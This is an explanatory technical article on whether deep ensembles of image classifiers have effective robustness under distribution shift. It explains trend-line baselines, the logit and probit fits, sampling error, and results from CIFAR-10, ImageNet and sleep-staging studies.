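# Effective robustness of deep ensembles: do ensembles gain accuracy under distribution shift beyond the in-distribution trend line?

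## Deep ensembles and accuracy under distribution shift

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks, trained separately on the same task, whose predictions are averaged. Averaging usually makes an image classifier more accurate. Researchers have also recommended ensembles because they do better than their members when the test images differ from the training images. It is hard to tell whether this is a separate benefit or just a result of the general gain in accuracy.

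A classifier has effective robustness if its accuracy under distribution shift is higher than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Suppose a network labels 90% of ordinary photographs and 60% of blurred ones correctly, and averaging the predictions of five such networks raises the scores to 92% and 64% (the figures are invented). If single networks (perhaps larger ones) that reach 92% on ordinary photographs also reach 64% on blurred ones, the ensemble is a better classifier but no more robust than others of its quality. If they typically reach only 62%, the ensemble has two percentage points of effective robustness. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) ask whether there is any reason to prefer an ensemble to a single network of similar accuracy.

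### Familiar and shifted test data

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct predictions on held-out data drawn in the same way as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of correct predictions on data that has the same classes but was collected or altered differently. Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the test data, whether it comes from a second round of photo collection or from artificial fog added to the images.

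Much of the work on ensembles uses models trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 consists of 32 by 32 pixel colour images in ten classes, each with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. According to *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), its creators took the images from a far larger web collection and filtered out those with wrong labels. ImageNet is bigger and harder, with roughly a million training images in 1,000 classes.

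CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are attempts to recreate the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets with new images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could and did not deliberately alter any images, so the shift comes from unintended differences between the original and new collections. Accuracy still fell by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet images.

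CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018), in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*, built it by combining CIFAR-10 with images that they selected from ImageNet and shrank. According to *Tom* (2021), a paper on training algorithms, the full set has 270,000 images, made up of all 60,000 from CIFAR-10 and 210,000 from ImageNet. More than a fifth of the images behind a score on the full set are therefore from CIFAR-10 itself. When Abe and colleagues use CINIC-10 as a shifted test, the shift comes from the ImageNet images, which were selected by a different procedure.

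CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C apply algorithmic corruptions, such as Gaussian blur or fog, to existing images at severities from 1 to 5. They follow the design in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which targets common corruptions rather than the worst-case changes an attacker would compute. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counts 75 corruptions in ImageNet-C, from 15 types at five severities each. Some experiments have used 16 or 19 types, so two averages "under corruption" may not cover the same corruptions.

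### What the ensemble computes

Each member of the ensemble turns an input $x$ into a list of probabilities, one for each class. Write $f_i(x)$ for the list from member $i$. With $M$ members the ensemble's prediction is the plain mean,

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x),$$

and its answer is the class with the highest mean probability. This differs from weight averaging, which averages the parameters of several networks and leaves one network to run.

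The standard method for building deep ensembles comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). It trains $M$ copies of one architecture from different random weights, each on the whole training set in a different random order, and averages their outputs. Lakshminarayanan et al. suggested five members. Older ensemble methods trained each member on its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. In Lakshminarayanan et al.'s experiments, resampling made the results worse, and random starting weights and ordering were enough to make the members differ.

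Suppose three members see a picture of a cat, and the third one mistakes it for a dog:

| | Cat | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Member 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Member 3 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

The mean favours "cat", so the ensemble is right where member 3 was wrong. Unlike in a majority vote, however, one confident mistake can outweigh two correct answers. If member 3 had put 0.95 on "dog" and 0.03 on "cat", the means would have been about 0.48 for "dog" and 0.44 for "cat". Averaging corrects members' errors when they fall on different images or come with low confidence. This happens on clean photographs as well as shifted data, so a gain under shift cannot by itself count as extra robustness.

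### OOD accuracy and OOD detection

The word "robust" is also used for a different task, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The test inputs in this task belong to none of the classes the model was trained on, so they have no correct label and accuracy is undefined. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat the task as a binary decision in which an input is flagged as unfamiliar if its uncertainty score reaches a threshold. In a common setup, the model is trained on CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar inputs come from SVHN, a dataset of digit images. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Chance performance is 0.5.

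A model can detect distribution shift well but classify the shifted data badly. Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, tested programs that classify sleep stages from electrical recordings of rodents. Somnotate, an older program that uses no deep network, had the lowest classification score on recordings from unfamiliar groups of animals. Yet its AUROC for telling those recordings from familiar ones was 0.86, against 0.81 for both deep ensembles. The unfamiliar recordings contained the same sleep stages, so the AUROC measures detection of shift rather than of new classes. Evidence that ensembles detect shift well therefore doesn't show that they are accurate on OOD data.

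### Why researchers expected ensembles to be robust

Much of the early case for deep ensembles concerned uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, where the error fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. Their tests on unfamiliar data used classes absent from training, with letters shown to networks trained on digits and other objects shown to networks trained on dogs. Ensembles made less confident predictions on these inputs, which is useful for detecting them but is separate from accuracy under shift.

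Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) brought OOD accuracy into the study of deep ensembles with *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They trained ten-member ensembles on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and compared them with single networks and several approximate Bayesian methods on 80 combinations of corruption and severity. The ensembles were the most accurate under shift on both datasets, and five members were enough for most of the benefit. On a third task, predicting clicks on advertisements, the ensembles' lead over the other methods generally widened as the shift grew. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, however, all the methods had similar accuracy when the digits were rotated or moved.

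Ovadia and colleagues also tested whether ensembles do better because ten networks have more capacity than one. They trained single networks with twice as many filters (the pattern detectors in each layer) and found them no more accurate than the narrower ones under medium to high shift. This is the best of the early controls, but it controls only for size, and only partly, because doubling the filters of a convolutional network multiplies its parameters by about four, while the ensemble multiplies them by ten. It also doesn't match the single networks to the ensemble on ID accuracy. If the wider networks were hardly better on clean images, there was little reason to expect them to be better on corrupted ones.

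Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, showed that networks started from different random weights compute different functions, while variants sampled around one trained network predict nearly the same things. They measured how far five sets of predictions diverged from their mean. On SVHN images, the divergence was 0.384 for independently trained networks and at most 0.155 for variants from a single training run. On CIFAR-10-C, the independent networks again diverged most, and the gap widened under shift. Fort and colleagues concluded that this diversity was why ensembles had performed best in the 2019 benchmark. However, they compared ensembles with other ways of producing predictions to average, not with a single network as accurate as the ensemble.

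*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, still treats deep ensembles as the method to beat. It describes five members as common practice and notes that training and storage requirements grow in proportion to the number of members, $M$. It also gives cautions about the method's "gold-standard" reputation, citing Abe and colleagues for one of them.

### Gains over a single member in 2026

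Two studies from 2026 give figures for what averaging adds. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested four-member ensembles on clean images and on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, the harshest level. Sørensen and colleagues trained two sleep-staging architectures, U-Sleep and CNN-GRU, on recordings from ordinary laboratory mice and averaged ten members. Their OOD score is a mean over five groups of animals that differed from the training mice in genotype, laboratory or species (one group consisted of rats). Instead of accuracy, they report macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms within each sleep stage and weights all stages equally. The figures below are comparable only within a row.

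| Study and model | Measure | ID: single → ensemble | OOD: single → ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zamyatin and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Accuracy, % | 94.1 → 95.2 (+1.1) | 55.8 → 57.5 (+1.7) |
| Sørensen and colleagues, U-Sleep | Macro F1, % | 89.7 → 91.7 (+2.0) | 76.0 → 82.1 (+6.1) |
| Sørensen and colleagues, CNN-GRU | Macro F1, % | 90.5 → 91.3 (+0.8) | 77.1 → 79.7 (+2.6) |

In every row, the accuracy gain in points is larger under shift. This alone does not show that the ensembles are robust, because the comparison depends on how the gain is measured. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble gained more points on corrupted images than on clean ones, but it eliminated nearly a fifth of the single network's errors on clean images and under 4% of its errors on corrupted ones.

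The same experiment also tested MC Dropout, which runs one network several times with randomly chosen units switched off and averages the results. It scored 93.6% on clean images, below the single network, and 57.8% on corrupted ones, matching the ensemble within the error margins. BatchEnsemble, a lighter design whose members share most of their weights, stayed close to the single network on both (93.8% and 54.7%). The full ensemble's marked improvement under corruption was in calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. Its average calibration error was 0.21, against 0.32 for the single network.

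The sleep results look more favourable to ensembles, and they come close to comparing an ensemble with a single network of equal ID performance. Sørensen and colleagues also tried stochastic weight averaging, which produces a single network by averaging one network's parameters over successive stages of training. For U-Sleep, that network scored almost the same as the ensemble on familiar recordings (91.5 to 91.7) but lower on shifted ones (78.0 to 82.1). For CNN-GRU, it beat the ensemble on familiar recordings (91.7 to 91.3) but lost on shifted ones (77.2 to 79.7). These results hint that ensembles do better under shift than their ID performance alone would predict, but the evidence is weak. The shifted scores for the weight-averaged networks have margins of about three points either way, and the ensembles' margins are probably too narrow, because the researchers drew their ensembles repeatedly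 from one pool of 20 networks. The comparison also covers only one training technique on two architectures, so it is little guide to where single networks in general would fall.

Neither study fits a trend line, the curve that predicts out-of-distribution accuracy from in-distribution accuracy across many single models, so neither shows whether ensembles exceed it. An ensemble that gains more accuracy under shift than in distribution may still be on the line, because better single models can show the same pattern. Recht and colleagues found that, across a broad range of classifiers, each extra point of accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set came with about 1.7 extra points on their new one.

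## How effective robustness is defined and computed

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced effective robustness as a formal measure in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They objected to the common practice in earlier research of crediting a method with robustness because it raised accuracy on a shifted test set. Many of those methods had also raised accuracy on the ordinary test set, and that increase was often enough to explain the gain under shift.

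### Effective and relative robustness

Write $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)$ and $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)$ for the accuracy of a model $f$ on familiar and shifted data, and $\beta(x)$ for the OOD accuracy that the trend line predicts at ID accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)).$$

On a plot with ID accuracy on the x-axis and OOD accuracy on the y-axis, $\rho$ is the model's vertical distance from the trend line in percentage points, and it is negative when the model is below the line.

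A network's effective robustness $\rho$ depends on the baseline models used to fit the line and on the pair of test sets. Taori and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that distort the training images in varied ways. Its effective robustness was 14.2 points on the artificial corruptions of ImageNet-C and −0.08 points on the new photographs of ImageNetV2.

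Relative robustness compares a modified model $f'$ with the model $f$ it started from, without any correction for ID accuracy:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f') - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f).$$

Taori and colleagues want both quantities to be positive. A method with positive $\tau$ and zero $\rho$ improves accuracy under shift, but only as much as the trend line predicts from its ID accuracy. A method with positive $\rho$ and negative $\tau$ lowers accuracy under shift, because the loss in ID accuracy outweighs the gain relative to the line. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, had this effect on a test that scores each model by its worst prediction among neighbouring video frames. On average, the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were 4.3 points above the line but 8.5 points less accurate under shift than the plain network.

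The two measures are linked. Each model's OOD accuracy is the line's prediction plus its effective robustness, and substituting this into the formula for $\tau$ gives

$$\tau(f') = \big[\beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f')) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f))\big] + \big[\rho(f') - \rho(f)\big].$$

The first bracket is the gain from moving along the line, and the second is the change in height above it. For an ensemble, $f$ is a member, or the average of the members. If the members are already above or below the line, the ensemble may be off it only because they are, so it helps to compare the ensemble's $\rho$ with theirs as well as with zero.

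### From two accuracies to a score

The calculation has six steps.

1. Choose the baseline models. Taori and colleagues used 78 "standard" ImageNet models, ranging from AlexNet to EfficientNet, and left out models with extra training data or a method meant to add robustness. If the question is about ensembles, they must stay out of the baseline too, or they will pull the line towards themselves. Abe and colleagues accordingly took their line from single models.
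2. Measure ID and OOD accuracy over the same classes, and transform both to a scale on which the trend is straighter. ObjectNet, a test set of objects in varied scenes, shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, so Taori and colleagues computed ID accuracy for that comparison on those classes alone.
3. Fit a straight line to the transformed accuracies of the baseline models.
4. Transform the new model's ID accuracy, read off the line's prediction and convert it back to an ordinary percentage.
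5. Subtract this prediction from the model's actual OOD accuracy. The result is in ordinary percentage points, whatever scale the fit used.
6. Attach an interval that reflects the limited number of test images and the uncertainty of the line.

For the transformation, Taori and colleagues used the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the resulting curve as

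$$\beta(x) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b\big), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x},$$

where $w$ is the slope, $b$ is the intercept and expit is the inverse of the logit. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, used the probit scale instead. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the curve becomes

$$\beta(x) = \Phi\big(w\,\Phi^{-1}(x) + b\big).$$

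Both scales stretch the regions near 0% and 100% accuracy. On the probit scale, the step from 90% to 95% is nearly three times as long as the step from 50% to 55%. This matches the intuition that cutting a classifier's error rate from 10% to 5% is a bigger achievement than cutting it from 50% to 45%.

Accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so, as Miller and colleagues note, it can follow a straight line only over a limited range. Recht and colleagues fitted their lines to untransformed accuracies. For CIFAR-10 they obtained

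$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}} = 1.69 \cdot \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{orig}} - 72.7\%.$$

This formula predicts a negative accuracy for any model below 43% on the original test set, and only 96.3% for a perfect one. The paper's best CIFAR-10 model scored 98.4% on the original images and 95.5% on the new ones. The formula predicts 93.6%, which would give the model 1.9 points of effective robustness. A probit line fitted to the other six models in the paper's summary table predicts 95.5%, which leaves no effective robustness. Six models are few for a baseline, but the example shows that the choice of scale alone can create a difference as large as the gains one would hope to find in an ensemble. Ensembles are especially prone to this error because they tend to be among the most accurate models.

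The baseline can also consist of more than one line. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Models weaker than the ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, while stronger models improve by at least eight points for each extra point on ImageNet. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted one line to models with accuracy below the ResNet-50's and another to models above it.

Even a large distance from the trend line is weak evidence of effective robustness when the line fits badly. Across the 78 standard models, the share of variance the line explains ($r^2$) rounds to 1.00 on ImageNetV2 but is 0.83 on YTBB-Robust, a set of video frames. Some kinds of shift have no useful trend line. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a paper on data pooled from several sources, found that a model's ID accuracy on its worst group of cases did not reliably predict its worst-group accuracy after the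 mix of labels within each source changed.

### An invented example

In an invented example, suppose that a set of single networks gives a probit line with slope 0.9 and intercept −0.4. A single model has an ID accuracy of 76%, which is 0.706 on the probit scale. Its predicted OOD accuracy on that scale is 0.9 × 0.706 − 0.4 = 0.236, which converts back to 59.3%. Suppose the model's actual OOD accuracy is also 59.3%.

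Averaging the predictions of several copies of the model raises ID accuracy to 78%. The same calculation then predicts an OOD accuracy of 61.6%. The table shows two possible results for the ensemble, along with a different method that lowers ID accuracy.

| Model | ID accuracy | Predicted OOD | Actual OOD | Relative robustness $\tau$ | Effective robustness $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 76% | 59.3% | 59.3% | (starting point) | 0 |
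| Ensemble on the line | 78% | 61.6% | 61.6% | +2.3 | 0 |
| Ensemble above the line | 78% | 61.6% | 63.1% | +3.8 | +1.5 |
| Method that costs accuracy | 70% | 52.9% | 55.0% | −4.3 | +2.1 |

The ensemble on the line gains 2.0 points on in-distribution data and 2.3 points under shift, and the line predicts the same gain under shift for any single network that reaches 78% in-distribution accuracy. If the ensemble instead scores 63.1% under shift, it gains 3.8 points. The line accounts for 2.3 of those points, and the remaining 1.5 are the ensemble's effective robustness. The method in the last row has the highest effective robustness in the table but is not worth using.

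### How small an effect the measure can detect

Test sets are finite, so every accuracy is an estimate. If a model labels a share $p$ of $n$ images correctly, the 95% interval around $p$ is roughly

$$\pm\, 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

CIFAR-10.1 has about 2,000 images, so the margin at 86% accuracy is about 1.5 points either way. For example, Recht and colleagues report that a 110-layer ResNet scored 85.2% on their new images, with an interval from 83.5% to 86.7%. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, so its margin is about one point even at 50% accuracy, where it is widest. Recht, Taori and Miller and their colleagues all use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come from the exact binomial distribution but differ little from this formula at these sample sizes. Taori and colleagues use a 99.5% confidence level. On a plot of some 200 models, about ten 95% intervals would be expected to miss the true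 accuracy, compared with about one 99.5% interval.

In the invented example, testing on 2,000 shifted images would give the ensemble's 63.1% accuracy a margin of error of 2.1 points, too wide to distinguish it from the predicted 61.6%. With 10,000 images, the margin shrinks to 0.9 points. The prediction is uncertain too, because it depends on an estimated ID accuracy. If that estimate also uses 10,000 images, the combined margin is about 1.3 points, slightly less than the effective robustness of 1.5 points.

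These margins treat the errors as independent, which makes them too wide for models tested on the same images. If a shifted test set happens to contain many hard photographs, the baseline models lose accuracy along with the ensemble, and the line drops too. Comparing answers image by image accounts for this shared difficulty. In another invented example, an ensemble tested on 2,000 images corrects 100 of a member's mistakes and makes 60 new ones. Its gain is 2.0 points, with a margin of about 1.2. With two separate tests on different images, the margin would be about 2.2, and the gain could be chance. For $\rho$, one can account for the shared difficulty by repeatedly resampling the test images and refitting the line each time.

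Models would still scatter around the trend line with more test images. Taori and colleagues drew a 95% band around each line by refitting it 1,000 times to models sampled with replacement. The band shows the uncertainty in the average trend, so an individual model can fall outside it without being unusual. Their table lists four ordinarily trained ResNet-50s with ImageNet accuracies between 75.7% and 76.1%. Their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 ranges from −0.77 to +0.31, a spread of more than a point with the same architecture and no robustness method. A single ensemble half a point above the line is therefore weak evidence that ensembling improves effective robustness. The same half-point gain across many ensembles, built from different architectures and checked on more than one test set, would be much stronger evidence.

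### What rose above the line in the original study

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Besides the 78 standard models, they describe 86 with a robustness method and 30 with substantially more training data. These counts add up to 194, and the paper does not explain the other 10. None of the 204 models was an ensemble of separately trained networks, so the study introduced effective robustness but did not test whether ensembles have it.

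For accurate models tested on new photographs, extra training data was the main thing that improved effective robustness, but it didn't do so reliably. The table shows some ImageNetV2 results.

| Model | Extra training data | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images in 11,000 classes | 76.2% | +2.09 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 1 billion Instagram images | 85.1% | +1.54 |
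| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | 300 million images from Google's JFT collection | 88.3% | +1.11 |
| ResNet-101 | The same JFT collection | 79.2% | −0.23 |
| BiT ResNet-101, triple width | Images from the full ImageNet collection | 84.8% | −1.35 |

The positive values are small, but they stand out from the scatter. No standard model in the study's list that is more accurate than a ResNet-50 exceeds +0.5. EfficientNet-L2's accuracy, for example, fell 7.5 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, while the line predicted a drop of 8.6.

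The number of training images alone does not seem to affect effective robustness. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on between a half and a thirty-second of the ImageNet training set, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) likewise states that training set size alone has no influence if the images come from the same distribution, and treats this as an important property of the measure. That paper concerns CLIP, a family of models that learn from images paired with text and lie well above the trend line of ImageNet-trained models.

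Shi and colleagues showed that such comparisons can depend on which test set counts as in-distribution. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned images. On ImageNetV2, the YFCC models appeared more robust when ID accuracy was measured on ImageNet, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when it was measured on a test set drawn from YFCC. A model tends to score low on an ID test set that doesn't match its training data, which lowers its predicted OOD accuracy and inflates $\rho$. Shi and colleagues instead predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies, fitting a plane rather than a line. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10.2, another recreation of CIFAR-10, this reduced the average effective robustness of ImageNet-trained models from 3.91 points to 0.56. An ordinary deep ensemble avoids this problem if its members and the baseline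 models share a training set, but an ensemble with members trained on other data does not.

Methods designed to add robustness did little to improve accuracy on new photographs, though there were exceptions on the video frames of YTBB-Robust. There, a ResNet-50 trained on images with JPEG compression damage was 5.4 points above the trend line (effective robustness) and 6.3 points above the plain network (relative robustness). On ImageNetV2, its effective robustness was −0.21. Taori and colleagues concluded that few models had both positive effective and positive relative robustness, and that none had large values of both.

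### Other things that people call robustness

A model can have high accuracy on shifted data but low effective robustness. Taori and colleagues give the example of two hypothetical models, one that scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% under shift, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate under shift, but they would call the first more robust because it loses only 5 points, compared with 14 for the second. Among real models, PNASNet was one of the most accurate networks in Recht and colleagues' study, with about 83% on ImageNet and 72% on ImageNetV2, yet Taori and colleagues give it an effective robustness of 0.21. A small ResNet-18 trained with extra data has a higher effective robustness, 1.74, although it scores 73.3% on ImageNet and is roughly ten points less accurate than PNASNet under shift.

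The size of the drop is also an unreliable substitute, because the drop usually shrinks as models improve. In Recht and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the 110-layer ResNet fell from 93.5% to 85.2%, a loss of 8.3 points, and a wide ResNet fell from 95.9% to 89.7%, a loss of 6.2. Both are within 0.3 points of the paper's trend line, well inside the sampling error, so the wide ResNet's smaller drop reflects its higher ID accuracy rather than greater effective robustness.

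Adversarial robustness is accuracy on images that an attacker has altered, usually with tiny changes computed to make that particular model fail. One ResNet-50 in Taori and colleagues' collection, trained with both adversarial examples and random noise, had an average accuracy of about 63% under their attacks, against 21% for an ordinary ResNet-50, but its effective robustness on the new photographs in ImageNetV2 was −0.31. Across the models outside the standard group, robustness to attacks had almost no correlation (−0.05) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

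## When the trend line is a fair baseline

Any error in the trend line's prediction becomes an error in a model's measured effective robustness. The measure works only where single models stay close to the line, which depends on the shift and the models.

### How closely single models follow the line

Most of the evidence for tight lines dates from 2021. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. For each pair of test sets, they fitted a line on the probit scale and computed $R^2$, the share of variance that the line explains. They fitted the CIFAR-10.1 line to 1,060 models and the ImageNetV2 line to 219.

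| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (recreated test set) | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 (recreated test set) | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 0.44 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| FMoW-WILDS (satellite images) | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
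| iWildCam-WILDS (wildlife photos), after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras, macro F1 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, from scratch | New cameras, macro F1 | 0.536 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS (tissue samples) | A new hospital | 0.40 |

On shifts where models fall close to the trend line, ordinary changes to training moved them along the line but not off it. Miller and colleagues varied the hyperparameters, cut the CIFAR-10 training set to as little as 1% of its size, and tested a ResNet after every epoch (one pass through the training data). In each case, the CIFAR-10.2 results followed the same line, with an $R^2$ of 0.99.

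One of these experiments included random forests, which are ensembles that average many decision trees. Miller and colleagues varied the number of trees from 10 to 200 on the satellite images, and the forests stayed on the trend line. This is only weak evidence about deep ensembles, because the depth of the trees varied too and forests that work on raw pixels are among the weakest models in the collection.

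A high $R^2$ can be misleading. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), which applies the same kind of test to tabular data, reports that researchers still tend to judge a line by its $R^2$. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting OOD accuracy, shows that a few outlying models with very low accuracy can raise $R^2$ even when the other models have no strong linear relation. Similarly, when the baseline models range from nearest neighbours to modern networks, their accuracies vary so widely that the line can explain nearly all the variance and still mispredict individual models' OOD accuracy by more than an ensemble is likely to gain.

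The average error in percentage points is more informative than $R^2$. In a collection of 148 models from Shi and colleagues, a single line fitted for CIFAR-10.1 had an $R^2$ of 0.996 but was off by 1.07 points on average. For CINIC-10, $R^2$ was 0.978 and the average error was 2.41 points. Some of that scatter arises because the collection mixes models trained on CIFAR-10, on ImageNet and on both. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for models trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 alone, the line predicts accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 to within one point. If they are right, an ensemble two points above that line would be a real exception to the trend.

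### Why the results form a line

Nothing obvious forces models to line up like this. Miller and colleagues show how it can happen in a toy problem with two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. On familiar data, the inputs of class $y$ follow a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, with mean $y\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The shift replaces $\mu$ and $\sigma$ with

$$\mu' = \alpha\mu + \beta\Delta, \qquad \sigma' = \gamma\sigma,$$

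where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are positive constants and $\Delta$ is a vector of length 1 in a random direction.

A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ answers with the sign of $\theta^\top x$, so it is right when $y\,\theta^\top x$ is positive. On familiar data this quantity has a normal distribution with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\lVert\theta\rVert\sigma$. Hence

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\lVert\theta\rVert\,\sigma}\right).$$

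Accuracy under shift has the same form with $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$. Substituting their definitions and moving to the probit scale gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The first term is a straight line with the same slope, $\alpha/\gamma$, for every classifier. The second depends on the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and the shift direction $\Delta$. If the classifier was trained without information about $\Delta$, this cosine is typically around $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, because two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. With $d = 3{,}072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine is within 0.05 of zero with at least 95% probability. If $\beta/(\gamma\sigma)$ is 1, a cosine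 of 0.05 changes OOD accuracy by about two percentage points when that accuracy is near 50%, and by less than one point when it is near 90%.

The result also covers ensembles that average the scores $\theta^\top x$ of several linear classifiers, because the average is itself a linear classifier whose weights are the average of theirs. If the members' weights don't depend on $\Delta$, neither does their average, so the ensemble falls near the same line however much its accuracy improves. Deep ensembles average the probabilities of nonlinear networks, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

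The line can fail when the theoretical model's assumptions don't hold. An attacker who knows the classifiers can choose $\Delta$ to hurt a particular one. Extra pretraining data may contain information about $\Delta$ and lift a classifier above the line. The line can also fail when the shift changes the covariance of the data, the pattern in which its values vary together. Miller and colleagues tested this last prediction on CIFAR-10 images. Standard Gaussian noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to vary together. Replacing it with noise that had the same covariance as the images raised $R^2$ from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good support for the theoretical model on one corruption, but it doesn't explain why fog, for example, gives such a tight line.

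*Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) gives a different explanation that doesn't assume normal distributions. It starts from the fact that image classifiers largely agree on which images are easy. For any two models, the dominance probability is the share of images that the less accurate model gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. Among 66 ImageNet models, it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs.

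Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and a weaker model is never right on an image that a stronger one gets wrong. All three are then right on the same 60% of images, the two better models on a further 10%, and only the best model on another 10%. A distribution shift changes how common each of these groups is. The slope of OOD against ID accuracy between the first two models is the factor by which the first 10% group grows or shrinks. The slope between the second and third models is the same factor for the second 10% group. If the two factors are equal, the three models fall on a straight line.

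A severe shift can make the factors very different. In Mania and Sra's counterexample, the first 10% group grows to 40% of the data and the other vanishes, so the models score 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points above the line through the other two. The changes from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 were milder. Groups of this kind shrank by at most 31% or grew by at most 38%, with a margin of less than one percentage point of the data. Mania and Sra prove that, under a shift of that size, the middle model in the 60–70–80 example can be at most 5.5 points off the line if the dominance probabilities are zero. If the three models make their errors independently, it can be 16.3 points off.

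A limit of 5.5 points is too loose to explain why real models fall within about a point of the line. But the argument does imply that, to rise well above the line under a mild shift, an ensemble would have to classify different images correctly than single models of similar accuracy do. If it only gets right the images that a better single network would also get right, it should stay close to the line.

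### Shifts without a usable line

In Camelyon17-WILDS, models classify whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the shifted images come from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, Miller and colleagues found OOD accuracies from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs left the trend line's $R^2$ almost unchanged, at 0.39. Varying the colours of the training images to mimic differences between hospitals raised it to 0.77, or to 0.95 when combined with averaging over runs. However, all the models trained this way had high ID accuracy, so the line might not hold for weaker ones.

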